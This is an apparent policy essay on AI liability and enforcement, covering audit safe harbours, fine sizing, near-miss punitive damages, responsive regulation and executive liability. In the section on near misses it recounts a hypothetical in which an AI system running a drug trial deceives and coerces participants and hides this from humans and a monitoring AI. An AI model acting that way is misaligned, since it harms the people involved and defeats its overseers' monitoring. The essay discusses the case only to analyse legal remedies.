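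In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon predicts that companies will hardly miss the old defences, because the new duties are clearer. The point holds for safe harbours in general. A company needs one most when it can't tell in advance what "reasonable care" means, and less when it can easily check whether it has complied, as with a duty to send an applicant an explanation within 30 days.

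Colorado gives companies some leniency. Until 2030, they have 60 days to cure a violation before they owe a civil penalty, though the attorney general can seek a court order immediately. The attorney general's office also said in October that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind anyone. However, a developer and a deployer can't use a contract to make one of them pay for the other's violations.

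### Does protection lead to better audits?

Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies won't volunteer for audits without a reward. An audit costs money, exposes secrets and may produce a damaging report. If enough companies accept audits in return for legal protection, auditors will find faults that would otherwise have hurt people.

This bargain has a problem even if every audit is honest. In a negligence case, a developer that took reasonable care should win without any special protection. The protection therefore changes the correct result only when the auditor has passed a careless developer, and that is when the victim most deserves to win. Careful companies do gain something, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, but the same protection denies compensation to the victims of careless companies.

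Protection also changes which auditor a company wants. Suppose a developer expects injury claims of $5 million a year. A strict auditor would insist on repairs that cost $3 million and reduce the claims to $1 million. A lenient auditor would pass the product as it is. The table shows the developer's total cost for the year, excluding audit fees.

| Developer's choice | No protection | A pass halves what it owes | A pass removes what it owes |
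|---|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor, with repairs | $4 million | $3.5 million | $3 million |
| Lenient auditor, no repairs | $5 million | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| No audit, no repairs | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Without protection, the repairs are worth making. With half or full protection, the developer buys an audit, as the supporters predict, but chooses the lenient one. Under full protection, its victims bear the whole $5 million. NTIA cited one organisation's warning about "liability-washing", in which companies seek outside audits to escape liability.

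The result depends on whether the developer can choose its auditor. If a regulator assigned the auditor, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, the developer couldn't pick a lenient one, and it would still have to pay for the repairs even if passing the audit gave it full protection. Strong legal protection is therefore much easier to defend when someone other than the developer appoints the auditor. The first version of SB 813 would have let certifiers compete for customers.

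Companies may not need a reward for being audited. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. And if the Business Software Alliance is right that California's mild clause will push companies into defensive audits, treating an audit as evidence already gives them a reason to have one. The association was arguing against the bill and may have exaggerated the pressure, but its fear is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a strong shield will persuade companies to be audited.

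### Conditions for losing protection

A legislature that still wants to give audited companies legal protection could withdraw it from those that abuse it. Concealment is an obvious reason to do so, since an audit based on doctored test results doesn't assess the real product. But this condition works only if victims can invoke it in court.

Michigan's experience with a legal shield for drug companies is discouraging. A 1995 state law protected them from most injury claims over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had bribed the agency or deliberately misled it. In 2004 a federal appeals court decided that patients could rely on these exceptions only if the federal government had itself found the bribery or fraud, so almost no one could use them. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008. Michigan repealed the shield in 2023.

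An AI law could avoid this by letting the court that hears the injury claim decide whether the developer hid anything. It should also make the developer prove what it disclosed, because the patient does not know what the auditor saw. The records that California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep would usually settle what was disclosed.

A developer should also lose protection if it knew about a problem and did not act. Suppose three hospitals tell the developer in April that its software gives low priority to women with heart attacks. The developer does nothing, and a patient is hurt in June. The certificate from March should not protect the developer. Similarly, a Utah law on data breaches gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised security framework, but they lose it if they had actual notice of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result.

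Under an "actual notice" rule, a company can keep its protection by not asking hospitals about errors. California's Senate Judiciary Committee identified the same flaw in SB 813. A better rule would also remove protection from companies that should have known about errors, and would require companies to monitor their products after the audit. SB 813's first version was much weaker. It let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation after a certified product caused significant harm, but developers kept their defence for any injury that happened while the certificate was valid.

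Protection should also lapse when the product changes materially, since the auditor tested a different version. SB 813's first version left each certifier to propose which updates would require a new certificate, and a certifier that wanted repeat customers might have set the threshold high. Lawmakers could adapt a definition in Colorado's new law, which treats an update as material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the software's outputs or performance in its intended use. That definition currently determines only when a developer must notify its customers.

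Even that definition wouldn't cover the hiring tool that failed because a jobs site introduced a new résumé template, since the developer hadn't changed anything. An expiry date would help, but the site introduced the template only six months after the audit, so a yearly certificate would still have been valid.

These conditions would deal fairly well with dishonest and inattentive companies, but they wouldn't help the first patient hurt by a fault that the developer and auditor had both carelessly missed and nobody had yet complained about. If she can't sue the developer, she has to seek compensation from the auditor, which may have little money and can argue that its contract excluded the fault.

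A state could avoid this by offering audited companies a smaller benefit. Connecticut did so for data breaches in 2021. A company that follows a recognised security framework doesn't have to pay punitive damages, which a court may award to punish a defendant, unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. It still has to compensate people for their actual losses. A similar rule for AI would give the hospital software's developer some reason to hire an auditor, while still letting the patient recover the full cost of her injury.

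## How severe should the consequences be?

A company that cares only about money will break a safety rule whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. A breach stops paying when:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a test before every release. By skipping the test, the developer can launch a model two months early and earn an extra $20 million. If the chance of a penalty is 5% and the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the expected penalty is only $50,000. Deterring this developer would take a fine above $400 million ($20 million ÷ 0.05).

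The alternative is to catch more breaches.

| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Fine needed to cancel a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $400 million |
| 12.5% | $125,000 | $160 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $40 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $20 million |

Better detection can't make a fine capped at $1 million an effective deterrent, though. Even if the state caught the developer every time, the developer would still keep $19 million from launching early.

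In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that a state could save money by employing few inspectors and imposing enormous fines. A 1% chance of a $2 billion fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $20 million. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey for an economics dictionary, gives several reasons not to go that far. Some offenders couldn't pay, and people may think it unfair to punish an unlucky few so harshly. Deterrence also depends on how likely companies think a fine is, and a developer that has seen three years pass without one may treat the chance as zero.

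The condition also leaves out reputation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites research suggesting that lawsuits deter companies more through damage to their reputation than through the money they lose. A $1 million fine might therefore deter a company more than the amount suggests if it comes with a detailed public finding, and less if the two sides settle quietly.

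### Fines based on gain, harm or turnover

A fine above $400 million would always deter the developer from skipping the test. Polinsky and Shavell instead aim to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Their basic formula for the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of a penalty. If skipping the test creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident, the expected harm is $10 million. With a 5% chance of a penalty, the fine should be $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05). The developer would still skip the test, since it gains $20 million and expects to pay $10 million. On their theory, this is the right result because the gain from launching early exceeds the expected harm.

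This reasoning makes sense for a rule that may be badly written, because it lets companies break the rule when compliance costs more than it saves. It makes little sense for lying to an auditor, which does society no good. Fines for dishonesty should therefore aim to exceed what the company gains by lying. The harm-based formula also requires somebody to know that the chance of an accident is one in 1,000.

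If a developer skips a required safety test, the state could fine it $200 million for the breach, or wait for an accident and fine it $10 billion. The developer might not have $10 billion, so the smaller fine is much easier to collect. This is a strong reason to penalise breaches even when they hurt nobody.

Legislators usually cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover. A $1 million cap is about 0.17% of annual revenue for a developer with sales of $600 million, and about 0.003% for one with sales of $30 billion. The EU's cap of 3% for most breaches of its AI Act would allow fines of about $18 million for the smaller developer and $900 million for the larger. If a breach gains the developer $20 million and has a 5% chance of being penalized, the larger fine is enough to deter it, but the smaller one isn't.

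Capping fines at a percentage of turnover deals with the problem that large companies barely notice fixed fines, but the cap isn't directly tied to what a company gained from the breach. It is particularly weak against a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. The EU partly solves this for large companies by applying a fixed cap when that is higher.

A cap could also be a multiple of the gain. US federal criminal law already lets courts fine an offender up to twice its gain or its victims' loss. In the example, that would be $40 million, which is enough to deter the company only if the chance of a penalty is above 50%. Prosecutors would also have to prove how much a two-month head start had earned. The most sensible cap is probably the highest of a fixed sum, a share of turnover and a multiple of the gain, so that a company can't avoid a large fine just because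 its turnover or provable gain is small.

### When larger fines stop working

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of damage. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may spend too little on safety when it builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

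Insurance helps only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. In Shavell's nuclear example, if the insurer can't tell how well a company trains its operators, the company has less reason to train them. An insurer could check fairly easily that an AI developer had run a test, but not whether its managers had taken the result seriously.

A huge liability can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a disaster and expects a ruinous judgment in a few years. It has little left to lose, so it may race to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

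Unclear standards also weaken deterrence. Suppose a court wrongly clears 20% of guilty developers who come before it and wrongly penalises 20% of innocent ones. Breaking the rule then raises a developer's chance of being penalised in court from 20% to 80%, so it adds only 60% as much to the expected penalty as it would with a perfect court. The fine needed in the first example rises from $400 million to about $667 million ($400 million ÷ 0.6). Careful companies may also waste money on precautions that only protect them from a mistaken verdict. The dispute over OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily such mistakes could happen, and clearer wording would cost much less than a larger fine.

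Penalties can also be too severe. An AI developer usually captures only part of the benefit of its work, so making it pay for all the harm may discourage products that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan's example is a freely downloadable model that helps some hackers but helps the people defending against them even more. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that meeting safety standards set in advance should sometimes block lawsuits and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Their conclusion is a better argument for a legal shield than most of those made for California's shield, but it depends on a regulator writing good standards.

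### Lawsuits or rules in advance?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine whether lawsuits or advance rules control a risk better:

- whether the companies or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for the harm
- whether injured people would actually sue
- how much each system costs to run.

A lawsuit fits the heart patient's case fairly well. She knows she was hurt, and the developer probably knows more about its software than any regulator does and can probably pay her. Rules set in advance would work better for the hiring tool, because most rejected applicants will never learn that software scored them.

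For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more than officials, which favours liability, but they couldn't pay for the worst disasters, which favours regulation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that lawsuits should fill gaps in regulation and support it, not replace it. Lawsuits take years, and harms such as election interference may give nobody grounds to sue. But courts can consider risks that no regulator foresaw, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in 50 US states than a single agency.

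*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows mathematically that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Each can make up for some of the other's failures, because regulators set some rules badly for lack of information, and liability doesn't cover harms that nobody sues over or can pay for.

### Making companies pay for near misses

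In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts can deal with disasters too large to compensate. A court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans and from another AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. They would normally receive $10 million between them. But a jury also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion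 (0.002 × $1 trillion), which is split among the participants as punitive damages, giving each another $20 million.

Weil admits that American law doesn't allow this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the actual loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional, and the multiple in this example is 200. Weil thinks state courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but prefers legislation because it would let companies know the rules in advance.

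Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the proposal would work even if it were legal. Small accidents that reveal a larger risk may be hard to find, and juries would estimate that risk inconsistently. Companies might also conclude that investing in good lawyers is less risky than investing in safety research.

The biggest difficulty is estimating the chance of catastrophe. If the jury had put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. At 2%, they would have been $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is partly right, but a regulator can require a test without deciding whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%, whereas under Weil's proposal that decision changes the damages a hundredfold.

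Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil accepts this in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal. He would award the extra damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the danger of a large one. He also concedes that his approach fails if companies expect few warnings before a catastrophe. For that case, he would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

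The attack on Hugging Face roughly fits the kind of near miss Weil describes, since more capable or more destructive agents could apparently have done far more damage. Under his proposal, OpenAI might have to pay for the risk of catastrophe its testing created, as well as for Hugging Face's losses.

Trout proposes that developers of the largest models pay the government a fee before each training run, and that the government cover the damage from a disaster. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, most of them independent, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. The scheme doesn't require a near miss, but the estimates could be just as unreliable as a jury's. The government couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction, so for the worst risks the fee is effectively a tax meant to make developers careful.

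*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours government backing modelled on the American nuclear scheme, with the government covering losses beyond what insurers and the industry can pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that such support can leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses. Weil rejects the nuclear model, arguing that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI. He thinks developers should therefore bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

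### Starting with advice and ending with a ban

Most breaches are nowhere near a catastrophe, and treating every one harshly would waste a regulator's time. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend a combination of persuasion and punishment. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common measures at the bottom. For an AI developer, the steps might be:

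1. advice on how to comply
2. a written warning with a deadline
3. a corrective order or a legally binding promise
4. a civil penalty
5. criminal prosecution
6. suspension of the product, or of the company's licence
7. permanent loss of the licence.

The regulator starts with advice and gets tougher only if the company doesn't cooperate. If the company starts to comply, the regulator eases off. Officials save their limited time for the worst offenders, and a company that made an honest mistake has no reason to hire lawyers and fight.

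Critics object that regulators seldom impose their most severe sanctions. Suspending a large company's product takes staff, evidence and political support, and the company's customers may depend on the product. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, mention a government department that deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled even to adjust its inspections. A regulator with that problem can't move quickly to harsher sanctions against any company.

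Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, explains that regulators are supposed to use their toughest measures rarely. The tougher the final measure, the greater the pressure on companies to settle matters before it is used. This works well if companies believe the threat. Gujarat's factories had good reason to believe it, because the regulator sometimes cut off plants' water or electricity, but employers had little reason to fear New York's hiring law.

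American frontier AI laws give regulators few ways to escalate enforcement. California can fine a developer under SB 53 but can't revoke its licence, because the law doesn't require one. The EU's AI Office has many more measures, from requests and binding commitments to daily penalties and a recall.

The pyramid is also a poor guide when a first breach could be disastrous. If a developer is about to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the regulator should stop the release immediately and consider the company's attitude afterwards.

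### Time to correct a breach

Some laws give a company time to fix a breach before it owes anything, as Colorado's does until 2030. This is reasonable when a law is new and its duties are unclear, or when an employer has posted its audit summary on the wrong web page. But it can reduce the expected penalty to zero. The developer that skipped the test to launch early could wait until the attorney general noticed, run the test within 60 days and keep the $20 million.

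A correction period should cover only breaches that a company can fully undo. It shouldn't be available to a company that broke the rule knowingly or has already used a correction period for the same duty. Even an honest company should have to give up what it earned from the breach and compensate anyone it hurt.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A company that discovers its own breach often has good reason to keep quiet about it. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive one of the worst effects of liability for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

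The law can offer a lower penalty to companies that report themselves. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the reduced fine only has to be slightly below what the company expects to pay if it stays silent. A company with a 5% chance of a $400 million fine expects to pay $20 million on average, so a certain fine of $19 million would be enough. The state saves the cost of an investigation, the fine still deters, and an early report may allow someone to stop the harm.

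A confession can also bring lawsuits. Suppose victims will claim $5 million if they learn of the breach. Silence then costs $20.25 million on average (5% of $405 million), while a confession costs $5 million plus the fine, so confessing is cheaper only if the reduced fine is below $15.25 million. Under California's $1 million maximum, even waiving the fine wouldn't make this confession worthwhile, because the lawsuits would cost $5 million and silence would cost only $300,000 on average. Low fines and poor detection therefore undermine self-reporting as well as deterrence.

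The discount should disappear once the company knows that investigators or journalists are about to find the breach. It also shouldn't reduce what victims receive. As a complement, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses an injury case should pay extra damages if it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.

The penalty for hiding a breach has to be higher than the penalty for the breach itself, or a company that has already broken the rules may have little to lose by lying. The EU's fines for high-risk systems do the reverse, with a maximum of 1% of turnover for misleading an authority and 3% for most other breaches. For example, a developer with a turnover of €1 billion that has broken the rules might face a 90% chance of a €30 million fine if it answers honestly, an expected cost of €27 million. If lying cuts that chance to 30% and adds a €10 million fine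 when the authority finds out, the expected cost falls to €12 million. Authorities can consider a company's cooperation when they set the fine, but the maximum for lying should still be higher.

### Should executives pay personally?

When a company pays a fine, the cost falls largely on shareholders and customers, most of whom had no say in the breach. The manager who ordered it may already have collected a bonus and left.

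Fining a manager is often ineffective, because the company can pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell note that the threat of prison can sometimes work where financial penalties can't. A company can punish its staff only financially, for example by dismissing them or withholding pay, and an employee's savings may be tiny compared with the harm they could cause.

Financial law offers a model. Since 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful. A similar law could require an AI executive to certify that the company had given its auditor complete and accurate information.

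For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan goes further and suggests that legislators could make a developer's officers and directors personally liable for the harm if the developer is legally responsible and had not regularly employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. The officers and directors couldn't pay for a disaster that had bankrupted the company, but they would have a strong reason to hire a good auditor beforehand. The rule would also encourage audits without shielding companies from victims' lawsuits.

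The main danger of criminal liability is that companies will choose someone to take the blame. A developer could make a junior safety manager sign every certificate while the chief executive avoided learning about problems. Talented people might also refuse safety jobs that carried a risk of prison. Criminal liability should therefore apply only to senior people who knowingly lied, hid a danger or ignored a clear warning, and not to anyone who honestly misjudged a new technology.

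### Matching the consequence to the failure

The consequences should differ across the five histories of the supermarket chain's hiring tool, and the same history can warrant mild or severe consequences depending on what each party knew. The table shows one possible scheme. In every case, the developer should also have to correct the tool, and the rejected applicants should be able to seek compensation.

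| What went wrong | Honest error | Carelessness | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrained the tool after the audit | New audit and time to correct | Penalty above what it saved by skipping the audit | Turnover-based fine |
| The audit left out age | Wider scope next time | Penalty for whoever ignored an obvious risk | Fine for a developer that left out age to hide a known gap |
| The auditor missed or hid the age gap | No penalty, but a better method | Retraining, suspension or a negligence claim | Removal from the register and a fraud claim |
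| A new résumé template caused the gap | Corrective order only | Penalty for failing to monitor results | Fine for hiding complaints or test results |
| Managers received the finding and did nothing | Warning, if they reasonably misunderstood it | Penalty for the company | Larger fine, and personal liability for those who knew |

This scheme is open to serious objections because a regulator has to prove what people knew, which takes time and rewards companies that avoid writing things down. A penalty based only on the harm would be much simpler to apply. But it would treat the developer that couldn't have foreseen the résumé template the same as the one that hid its auditor's report, giving neither a reason to be more honest. A reasonable compromise is to presume carelessness when a company can't produce the records the law requires it to keep.

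Others would say the scheme is too lenient on honest error. The older applicants lost the same interviews whether the developer lied or had bad luck, and companies may become more careful if they know an excuse won't reduce the penalty. Strict liability for compensation answers much of this objection, since the developer would pay the applicants without the state having to find it at fault.

Repeated breaches deserve harsher treatment because they suggest that the earlier penalty was too small or that the company can't control its own systems. New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty after a first violation, but $3 million wouldn't deter a developer that gains $20 million from each breach. If a company keeps breaking the same rule after fines that exceed its gains, the state should restrict or suspend the activity. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the case for removing a dangerous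 company from a market doesn't depend on how likely the state was to catch it, since the purpose is to prevent the next accident. How many breaches justify that step is a political judgement, especially when millions of people use the product.
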